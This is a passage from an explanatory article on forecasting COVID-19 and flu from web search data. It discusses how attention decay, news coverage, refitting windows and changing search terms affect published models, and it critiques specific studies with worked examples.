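A forecaster who fits the factor on six weeks of cases ending a week ago uses data that are 28 days old on average. With a decline of 1% a day, the ratio is then e<sup>−0.28</sup> = 0.76, so the estimate is 24% too low. As long as the decline continues, the error persists as new data arrive, because the data in the moving window are always 28 days old on average.

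A shorter window reduces the lag but makes the factor noisier. The next table assumes a decline of 1% a day, independent daily noise of 50% and no reporting delay.

| Window | Error from fading attention | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −3% | 19% |
| 14 days | −7% | 13% |
| 28 days | −13% | 9% |
| 56 days | −24% | 7% |

A window of about two weeks works best here. ARGO's two-year window would be useless for a disease whose searches fade this fast, because the data in it are a year old on average. The long window works for seasonal flu because search habits change slowly enough.

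The drifting model has the same problem. With *G* = 0.2, its data are effectively (1 − *G*) / *G* = 4 days old, plus any reporting delay. Because a random walk is as likely to go up as down, the model never forecasts a fall in propensity from one day to the next. Adding a trend to the walk, estimated from the data, removes the lag when the decline is steady. But the model then overshoots when attention levels off, as a fixed decay formula does.

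Forecasting further ahead makes the training data older. A model that predicts cases 14 days ahead must be trained on past searches paired with case counts from 14 days later, so even the newest searches in the training data are two weeks old. With a 21-day window, they are about 24 days old on average. If searches per case fall by 1% a day, a forecast based only on searches would be 21% too low on the day the forecaster refits the model.

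### Using searches only for growth

Forecasters can avoid the scaling factor altogether by starting from the last known case count and using searches only for the change since then:

cases today = last known cases × (searches today / searches on the day of that count).

Suppose the last count, two weeks ago, was 10,000 cases, and daily searches have since risen from 2,000 to 2,600. Scaling the count by the rise in searches gives an estimate of 13,000. This is correct if the propensity to search has stayed constant, whatever its value. If it has fallen by 1% a day, the true number is about 15,000 and the estimate is 13% too low (1 − e<sup>−0.14</sup>). The error depends only on how much the propensity has changed in the 14 days since the count, so it does not accumulate over the epidemic.

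The ratio of two single days is noisy, so a forecaster would normally compare weekly averages. Background searches still dampen the estimated growth. A fitted exponent can partly correct for this:

cases today = last known cases × (searches today / searches then)<sup>*β*</sup>.

If half of all searches are background, a doubling of cases multiplies total searches by 1.5, so the exponent *β* is ln 2 / ln 1.5, or about 1.7. *β* has to change with the size of the epidemic, because background searches make up a smaller share of the total near a peak. A burst of news-driven searches inflates the growth estimate, and an exponent above 1 amplifies the error.

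### Correcting a biased signal against a trusted one

*Correcting for heterogeneity in real-time epidemiological indicators* (Rumack, Rosenfeld and Townes, 2023) proposes a more general method for data that arrive quickly but have biases that differ between places and change over time. The method uses a slower but more trusted "guiding" signal to estimate and remove the bias.

The method arranges the bias in a table, with a row for each place and a column for each day, and assumes that a few shared patterns explain most of it. With one pattern,

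bias(place, day) = *a*(place) × *b*(day).

For searches, *b* could represent a national decline in attention, and *a* would measure how strongly each place follows it. This is a compromise between a single rate for all places and the Tokyo network's separate rate for each ward. The method assumes that the bias changes smoothly over time.

The method assumes that bias changes smoothly, so it removes only gradual changes in the ratio of searches to hospital admissions. It treats a decline over six months as bias but leaves a jump within a week in the corrected series. Such a jump could be an early sign of a new wave, though it could equally reflect news coverage. If the corrections are allowed to change very quickly, the corrected series reproduces the guiding signal and contains no early information.

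Any fault in the guiding signal carries over into the corrected data. If reported cases are the guide and testing declines, the method treats the missing cases as a bias in the searches. Rumack and colleagues had no true infection counts to check against, so they used maps and plots to argue that the corrected data were more consistent.

### What searches add once recent cases are in the model

A model that uses recent case data is already fairly accurate, so adding search data can improve its forecasts less. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) measured the improvement for 306 US hospital regions from June to December 2020. Their basic model forecasts case rates 7 to 21 days ahead from the current rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier. They added one data source at a time to this model, including Google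 searches for loss of smell or taste.

The models were refitted every day on the latest 21 days of data. The window could be this short because each fit pooled all the regions, giving 6,426 observations. Pooling assumes that one set of coefficients suits the whole country. This is doubtful for search levels, because Google scales its symptom data separately for each region. A second model predicted which regions would see cases rise by at least 25% in a week. It used weekly growth in searches, so the regional scales cancelled out.

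All five sources tested improved both kinds of forecast. For most sources, the gains were largest when cases were flat or falling. But searches also helped noticeably when cases were rising, which is when a model of past cases does worst because it tends to react late.

The study probably overstates what searches could have added in real time. McDonald and colleagues used the case data exactly as they stood on each forecast date, but they used the final search values with no delay. Google began publishing those values only in September 2020, and always at least a week late. A week's delay would remove much of the advantage gained from people searching before they get tested.

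Rabiolo, Alladio and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Epidemic by Integrating Symptom Search Behavior Into Predictive Models*, report a similar gain in nine countries. They fitted models on 30 days of data and forecast the next 14, and the median error was 1.56 with searches and 1.87 without. But they forecast a composite index instead of cases, and only one version of the index included searches. The two errors are therefore for different quantities, and the 17% difference is weak evidence that searches improve forecasts of cases.

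Hospital admissions are harder to forecast, because even reported cases help little. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* found that cases ran only slightly ahead of admissions in California and Massachusetts, and that adding them did not consistently improve forecasts. Searches could still help if they come earlier than test results. Wang and colleagues (2022) extended ARGO to forecast US COVID-19 admissions two weeks ahead, and over 2021 it had smaller errors than other publicly available models. The models differed in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from searches.

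In England, Mellor and colleagues added data on web searches and on contacts with the National Health Service's advice line to two-week forecasts of hospital admissions. Officials used these forecasts in 2022. The extra data helped most when the trend was about to change, which agrees with the US result for rising cases. Because the models combined several early indicators, searches may account for only part of the improvement.

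More recent evaluations are less encouraging. In the 2026 tests by Velichko and Mahmoud, most illness-related searches made forecasts less accurate than those based on past cases alone. They fitted their models to 240 days of data and then forecast the next 160 days without refitting, so the link was about 200 days old on average. Weekly refitting might have improved the results, but refitting is not enough on its own. Djorno and colleagues, two of whom helped create ARGO, also had to clean the search data before it improved their flu forecasts.

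Xu, Du and Gardner link the declining usefulness of searches to chatbots. As searches predict less, refitting would give them less weight, and the model would come to rely on past admissions. It would remain about as accurate as a model without searches, but would give no earlier warning.

### When the reference series is late or stops

All these methods need a steady supply of official figures, but forecasters most want search data when those figures are missing. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) estimates new infections from reported cases by working backwards through the usual delay between infection and report. It then fits five indicators, including searches for loss of smell or taste, to those estimates. Because of the delay, the most recent days have no infection estimates, so the model has to apply a link fitted to earlier days to the latest searches.

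Re-estimating the link from recent data also carries over errors in case counts that are corrected only later. In the data that McDonald and colleagues used, reported cases around Charlotte, North Carolina, spiked in the autumn of 2020 before a correction on 19 October lowered them. If a backlog doubles the reported cases in the last week of a three-week window, the average ratio of cases to searches rises by a third, and so does every estimate until the correction arrives. A shorter window lets the estimates adjust faster to changes in attention, but it also makes them more sensitive to reporting errors.

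If the official figures stop, the link can no longer be updated, but attention continues to change. Suppose the scaling factor was based on data 28 days old when the last report came out, and the propensity to search keeps falling by 1% a day. Sixty days after that report, the estimate is 59% too low. Using searches only to estimate growth since the last count makes it 45% too low. A model that lets the link drift does no better on average, but its margin of error widens. With random steps of 11% a day, after 30 days without data the true factor could plausibly be three times the estimate or a third of it.

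US hospitals did not have to report their COVID-19 and flu admissions from 1 May to 31 October 2024. The fault that lowered the values in Google's symptom dataset occurred in the same months. A forecaster re-estimating the link from admissions would have had data only from hospitals that kept reporting voluntarily, and would have found it hard to tell the fault from a real fall in illness.

Some places never had official flu data with which to re-estimate the link. By 2014 Google Flu Trends covered 29 countries, and Stefansen described it as especially helpful for those without official flu tracking. But the version updated with official data during the season ran only in the United States, and Stefansen left open whether Google could extend it. A country without flu counts would have to use a link estimated elsewhere and could not tell when that link had stopped working.

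## Removing news-driven searches and updating the search terms

Refitting adjusts the scaling factor and stops working when there are no new case figures. Forecasters can also change the search data before scaling it, by subtracting searches that news coverage prompts, choosing terms that healthy people rarely search for, or replacing terms as public interest shifts.

### Searches that start with a news story

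On 16 March 2020 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published an interview in which the virologist Hendrik Streeck described loss of smell and taste as symptoms of COVID-19, and news outlets in many countries repeated it within days. In *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data*, Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues (2020) tracked searches for both symptoms in 17 countries. In 15 of them, searches for smell loss began to rise in the week of the interview or the week after. Some of these countries already had large epidemics and others had hardly any cases, so illness cannot explain why searches rose at the same time. In Italy and Switzerland, the two exceptions, searches had started to rise earlier.

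Searches for hydroxychloroquine, ivermectin and remdesivir give a cleaner test, because few people searched for these drugs before the pandemic. Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues (2026), in *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic*, compared daily searches for the drugs with news coverage of them in US states from 2019 to 2022. A standard-sized increase in coverage was associated with 13% to 21% more searches on the same day, depending on the drug. The link was much weaker when they used searches to predict coverage.

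Such spikes can also have causes other than news. In late June 2017, searches related to the common cold jumped for a single day in every region of Spain. *Prediction of Asthma Hospitalizations for the Common Cold Using Google Trends* attributes the jump to a television cartoon episode called *Qué catarro* ("What a cold"). A correction based on news articles would leave that spike in the data.

### A search score built without case data

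In the spring of 2020 no country had enough case data to train a model, so Lampos and colleagues built a search score from symptoms alone. They took 19 symptoms from a survey of 381 early British patients and added up the searches for the different wordings of each one. They smoothed each total, removed its long-term trend and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, much as in the Tokyo network. The score is a weighted average of these series:

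*g*(*t*) = [*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + … + *w*<sub>20</sub>*x*<sub>20</sub>(*t*)] / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>20</sub>).

The weight of a symptom is the share of patients who had it. In the list that Lampos and colleagues published with their preprint, cough has a weight of 0.777, fever 0.601, loss of smell 0.291 and seizure 0.008. The twentieth series covers names of the disease, such as "coronavirus", and has a weight of 1, on the reasoning that patients also look up the disease itself. It makes up 14% of the total weight, more than any symptom, although many healthy people also search for these names.

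The weights also don't account for how common a symptom is among people without the disease. Cough counts 2.7 times as much as loss of smell, though a cough is far more likely to come from an ordinary cold.

### Using the news to decide how much to keep

Lampos and colleagues assume that the score has two parts, one from infected people and one from people who are only concerned. The infected part is a proportion *γ* of the whole:

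*g*<sub>infected</sub> = *γ* × *g*, with *γ* between 0 and 1.

To estimate *γ*, they predict the score with two models. One uses only the score's last two values:

*g*(*t*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*g*(*t* − 1) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*g*(*t* − 2) + *b*<sub>1</sub> + error.

The other also uses the news:

*g*(*t*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*g*(*t* − 1) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*g*(*t* − 2) + *v*<sub>1</sub>*m*(*t*) + *v*<sub>2</sub>*m*(*t* − 1) + *v*<sub>3</sub>*m*(*t* − 2) + *b*<sub>2</sub> + error.

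Here *m* is the share of that day's news articles that mention COVID-19. It comes from a collection of about 10 million articles, 2.5 million of which mentioned the disease. The researchers fit both models on the latest 56 days, predict the next day's score and compare the sizes of the two errors. If the news does not improve the prediction, *γ* is 1 and the whole score stays. Otherwise,

*γ* = error with news / error without news.

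They then average *γ* over seven days, with today counting fully, yesterday half, the day before a third, and so on.

Suppose the score is 0.60, the model without news predicts 0.50 and the model with news predicts 0.57. Their errors are 0.10 and 0.03, so *γ* is 0.03/0.10 = 0.3. If *γ* was 1 on each of the previous six days, the weighted average is 0.73 and the corrected score is 0.60 × 0.73 = 0.44.

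The ratio *γ* measures how much the news helps to predict the score, not the share of searches that healthy people make. Suppose that coverage is steady and healthy people make 3,000 of the 5,000 searches every day. Yesterday's score then predicts today's very well, the news adds nothing, and none of the 3,000 searches are removed. The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of the errors. Errors of 0.010 and 0.003 give the same *γ* of 0.3 as errors of 0.10 and 0.03, although in the first case the news accounts for a tenth as much of the score.

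The method can also remove searches that the news did not cause. *γ* falls whenever the news improves the prediction, even if searches fall as news coverage increases. That may have happened in the United States, where *Understanding Health Communication Through Google Trends and News Coverage for COVID-19* found that the number of articles jumped at the end of March 2020, just as searches began to fall. Chance improvements in the prediction also lower the score, and chance worsening can't offset them because *γ* is never above 1.

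### The corrected curves in eight countries

The correction lowered the score by 16.4% on average in the two weeks before and after its peak, and by 3.3% at other times. It visibly flattened the peak in the United States, Australia, Canada and Italy.

The next table splits the 16.7-day average lead over reported cases by country and adds the lead over deaths, which Lampos and colleagues estimated in the same way.

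| Country | Lead over reported cases (days) | Lead over deaths (days) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 25 |
| United Kingdom | 24 | 23 |
| Australia | 6 | 19 |
| Canada | 31 | 35 |
| France | 10 | 17 |
| Italy | 14 | 18 |
| Greece | 12 | 18 |
| Average | 16.7 | 22.1 |

The average leaves out South Africa, where the best shifts were 53 and 52 days, perhaps because of limited testing or uneven internet access.

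In the United Kingdom, searches led reported cases by a day more than they led deaths, although patients normally test positive before they die. Reported cases must have run late, probably because testing expanded during the wave. Deaths depend less on testing, so the 22.1-day lead over deaths is probably the better guide. COVID-19 deaths typically occurred two to three weeks after symptoms began, so most of this lead would be expected if people searched when they fell ill.

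It is less clear that the correction made the score more accurate. For England, the researchers compared the score with the share of positive swabs in a scheme run by family doctors, which included many patients without COVID-19 symptoms. The correlation was 0.816 without the correction and 0.855 with it, a difference small enough to be chance in weekly data from a single wave. They also fitted a model to Italian cases and applied it to England by matching Italian search terms with English ones, and its correlation was 0.954. Fitting to case data, even another country's, may therefore deal with news-driven searches better than measuring the news does, though this model also carries over the quirks of Italian testing.

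Lampos and colleagues did not test whether the correction improves forecasts. They added only uncorrected searches to a model based on past deaths, which reduced its error 14 days ahead by about a third. Repeating the latest death count was almost as accurate as the model with searches at 14 days and slightly more accurate at 7.

Removing every news-driven search would solve only part of the problem. In the invented two-wave example, it raises the estimate for wave 2 from 4,800 cases to 12,000, but the true number is 30,000. The estimate is still too low because ill people search less often than before, and the news models have no term for that decline.

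### Better measures of what people read

The number of news articles is a crude measure of what prompts people to search. Remdesivir stayed in the news throughout 2020, yet Ricotta and colleagues found that searches for it peaked in late April and quickly fell. When COVID-19 already dominates the news, a story about a single symptom can also set off a burst of searches while barely changing the disease's total share of coverage.

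Clicks on news items show what people read. *Estimating Rare Disease Incidences With Large-scale Internet Search Data* describes an earlier system that improved detection of hand, foot and mouth disease by combining searches with news clicks. Search companies hold click data, but outside researchers rarely do.

### Comparing one area with others

National news stories raise searches everywhere, so comparing places can cancel their effect without any news data. *Providing early indication of regional anomalies in COVID-19 case counts in England* (Yom-Tov, Lampos and colleagues, 2022) compared Bing searches across England's 173 upper-tier local authority areas. For each area, it found others with similar search rates in one week and used them to predict the area's rate the next week. An area whose searches rose well above the prediction might have a local outbreak.

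If a television report makes everyone 50% more likely to look up "fever", the predicted rate also rises by 50%, and no area stands out. A national fall in people's tendency to search cancels out in the same way, whereas subtracting news-driven searches cannot correct for it. However, the method only shows which areas differ from the rest, so it does not estimate the number of infections and misses a wave that arrives everywhere at once.

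The researchers sent the results to England's public health agency every week and later checked them against unusual rises in reported cases. They measured accuracy as the chance that an area with such a rise scored higher than an area without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy reached 0.82 in the first wave, with about a week's warning, and fell to about 0.70 in the summer of 2020. From September 2020 it was not significantly better than guessing.

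Yom-Tov and colleagues tracked only "cough" and "fever" throughout. They note that the words most closely linked to cases changed over time, so switching words might have kept the warnings useful. They also mention changes in testing, new variants and "COVID fatigue" as possible reasons the warnings became less useful, but they cannot separate these causes with their data.

### Symptoms that few healthy people have

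Some search terms need less correction because mainly patients type them. Suppose 10,000 people fall ill each day, 77.7% of them with a cough and 29.1% with a loss of smell, as in the British survey, and one in five patients looks up each symptom they have. Suppose also that 5,000 people a day look up a cough for other reasons, and 50 look up a loss of smell.

| | Searches by patients | Other searches | Total | Total if cases double | Rise |
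|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 1,554 | 5,000 | 6,554 | 8,108 | 24% |
| Loss of smell | 582 | 50 | 632 | 1,214 | 92% |

Loss of smell is the better signal although fewer patients have it. What counts is how rare the symptom is among everyone else.

Lampos and colleagues pooled data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada up to May 2020. Searches for rash, pink eye and loss of smell correlated with reported cases at 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49, while cough, fever and fatigue were not among the best terms. In a regression on all the terms together, "blue face" contributed 27% of the estimated cases and loss of smell 13%.

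Part of this result probably has little to do with patients. Only 5% of patients in the British survey had a rash, yet rash had the highest correlation of any symptom. Health authorities had listed a bluish face as an emergency warning sign, and healthy readers may have looked it up. Sneezing also had a high correlation (0.55), but the data end in late May, and in three of the four countries sneezing rises every spring with the pollen. Because the analysis covers a single wave in each country, any search that happened to rise in March and April would correlate well.

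In the English Bing data, by contrast, the terms with the highest typical correlation with local cases during the first wave were cough (0.38), pneumonia (0.32) and sore throat (0.31), ahead of loss of smell (0.28). Small numbers may explain the difference. Bing handled only about 5% of searches in England, and some areas had little more than 10,000 Bing users a week. If one user in 5,000 looks up loss of smell, that is two people in such an area, and chance could easily make it none or four. If one in 100 looks up cough, that is 100 people, give or take ten. Searches for a rare symptom are therefore better suited to national forecasts than to local ones.

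### How fame spoils a good symptom

Searches for loss of smell tracked cases best while hardly anyone knew that it was a symptom of COVID-19. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues compared daily searches for smell and taste loss with new cases in eight countries up to 15 March 2020, the day before the interview with Streeck. The correlation was 0.80 in Italy, 0.74 in the United Kingdom, 0.57 in Spain and 0.55 in France, all of which had growing epidemics. In Germany, the United States and Brazil it was about zero. Before the interview, Italy had the most such searches relative to its population. Afterwards, France, the United Kingdom and Spain, where epidemics were also growing fast, overtook it. But searches also surged in Germany and the United States, where they had shown no link with cases.

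In the invented example, patients make 92% of the searches for loss of smell. If a news story prompts 3,000 healthy people a day to look it up, the patients' share drops to 16% and "cough" becomes the better term. If cases then double, total searches for loss of smell rise by 16%.

News coverage can keep distorting search data after the first headlines. Sato, Mano and colleagues (2021), in *Need of care in interpreting Google Trends-based COVID-19 infodemiological study results*, tested symptom words in Japan and eight English-speaking countries up to October 2020. "Loss of smell" was the only term that helped to predict reported cases in all nine. When the model for Japan also included weekly counts of articles mentioning the symptom, searches no longer added significant information (*P* = 0.26). The searches could still have been useful, because journalists write more about smell loss when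 more people have it, so the article counts may already contain some of the same information.

More personal wording might separate patients from curious readers, since a healthy person has little reason to type "I can't smell". Asseo and colleagues added such phrases to their search terms and saw no change in the trend. But the terms also included far more popular phrases such as "loss of smell", which would have dominated the total, so the result is weak evidence of how the personal phrases trend alone.

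### Replacing the words every few months

If every good term wears out, a forecaster can keep looking for new ones. Ahn, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Time-Varying Public Interest for COVID-19 Case Prediction in South Korea*, automated this search in five steps:

1. They collected COVID-19 articles from eight South Korean news outlets, four months at a time, and trained a word embedding on each batch with Word2Vec, software that judges a word's meaning by the words around it.
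2. They picked the 100 words closest to "Corona" and downloaded daily search volumes for these and for "Corona" itself from NAVER.
3. They shifted each word's searches by 0 to 14 days and kept the shift with the highest correlation with cases.
4. They compressed the shifted series into a few combined ones that kept 90% of the variation.
5. They fitted a regression on these and on the number of cases in the past three days.

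Closeness in the second step is the cosine similarity of two words' lists of numbers, *u* and *v*:

similarity = (*u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + …) / (length of *u* × length of *v*).

It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The regression is an elastic net. Like ARGO's lasso, it penalises large weights, but it adds a penalty on their squares:

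sum of squared errors + *λ*<sub>1</sub> × (sum of absolute weights) + *λ*<sub>2</sub> × (sum of squared weights).

The extra penalty makes the model spread weight across similar series instead of picking one. Ahn and colleagues fitted the model on the first three months of each four-month window and tested it on the last. They moved the window forward a month at a time, which gave 19 tests between February 2020 and November 2021.

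They compared the updated search terms with two fixed lists from earlier research: the 19 symptoms Lampos and colleagues used and the terms Husnayain and colleagues chose for South Korea. These results are for forecasts ten days ahead.

| Model | Average error | Correlation with actual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases only | 52% | −0.07 |
| With 19 fixed symptoms | 49% | 0.21 |
| With fixed terms chosen by experts | 160% | 0.09 |
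| With updated words | 37% | 0.31 |
| With updated words, Google data instead of NAVER | 42% | 0.19 |

The correlation for the updated words was significantly higher than for the cases-only model at 9, 10 and 11 days ahead, but not at the other horizons from 1 to 14 days. With Google data, the gain at ten days was not significant (*P* = 0.15). The tests compare each model only with the cases-only model, so they do not show that updated words beat a fixed list of symptoms. A correlation of 0.31 means that the forecasts captured about a tenth of the variation in cases within a month.

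### From the disease to policy to fatigue

The useful search terms changed as the epidemic went on. In the first outbreak they named the disease or similar ones, such as "Corona", "influenza" and "MERS", a coronavirus disease that had caused an outbreak in South Korea in 2015. Searches for these terms rose and fell on the same days as cases. In the winter of 2020/21, "government" and "pandemic" worked best, and searches for them ran about nine days ahead of cases. During the Delta wave of 2021, "Corona" correlated only weakly with cases, while "economic crisis" and "anxiety" correlated strongly, which Ahn and colleagues interpret as a sign of public fatigue.

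These last terms followed the rise in cases, so they gave no early warning. The model also correlated relatively weakly with actual cases in this period. By then it was no longer measuring illness, because symptoms don't lead people to search for "economic crisis". Terms of this kind predict cases only as long as the public reacts to an outbreak in the same way.

The method also depends on news coverage, whose influence Lampos and colleagues tried to remove. South Korean outlets published fewer COVID-19 articles after Omicron arrived in December 2021, even as cases soared. The tests end in November 2021, so they do not show how well the model works when journalists, as well as the public, lose interest.

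### Chance matches in short windows

Short training windows let the search terms change with public interest, but they make chance correlations more likely. A three-month window contains about 90 days. If 100 unrelated terms had independent daily values, the best of them would still correlate with cases at about 0.26 by chance. Real searches and cases change slowly, so 90 days may hold no more information than ten independent days. The best unrelated term would then reach about 0.74, and choosing the best of 15 time shifts for each term would raise this further.

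Sato and colleagues checked 54 English symptom words, or 60 Japanese ones, in each country. A median of 33 words per country correlated significantly with cases. After they removed trends, tested whether each word improved a prediction and corrected for the number of tests, the median fell to 10.

The gains in South Korea may also be somewhat inflated, because Ahn and colleagues appear to have trained each word embedding on all four months of news, including the month being forecast. A forecaster at the start of that month could not have known that "Delta variant", for example, was about to become a common phrase. Training the embedding on only the first three months would remove this advantage.

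Filtering search terms by meaning helps exclude those that only happen to correlate with illness. In lecture slides on their earlier flu research, Lampos and colleagues describe how selection by correlation let in winter searches such as "NBA injury report" and "heating oil". They then scored each search by how close it was to words such as "flu", "fever" and "hospital" and how far from words such as "Bieber" and "Wikipedia". Requiring both a suitable meaning and a good correlation cut the average error for English flu rates by 12.3%. A similar filter on the South Korean words, built around symptoms instead of the word "Corona", would have kept out "economic crisis". But it would also have left the model with fewer words once people stopped looking up their symptoms.
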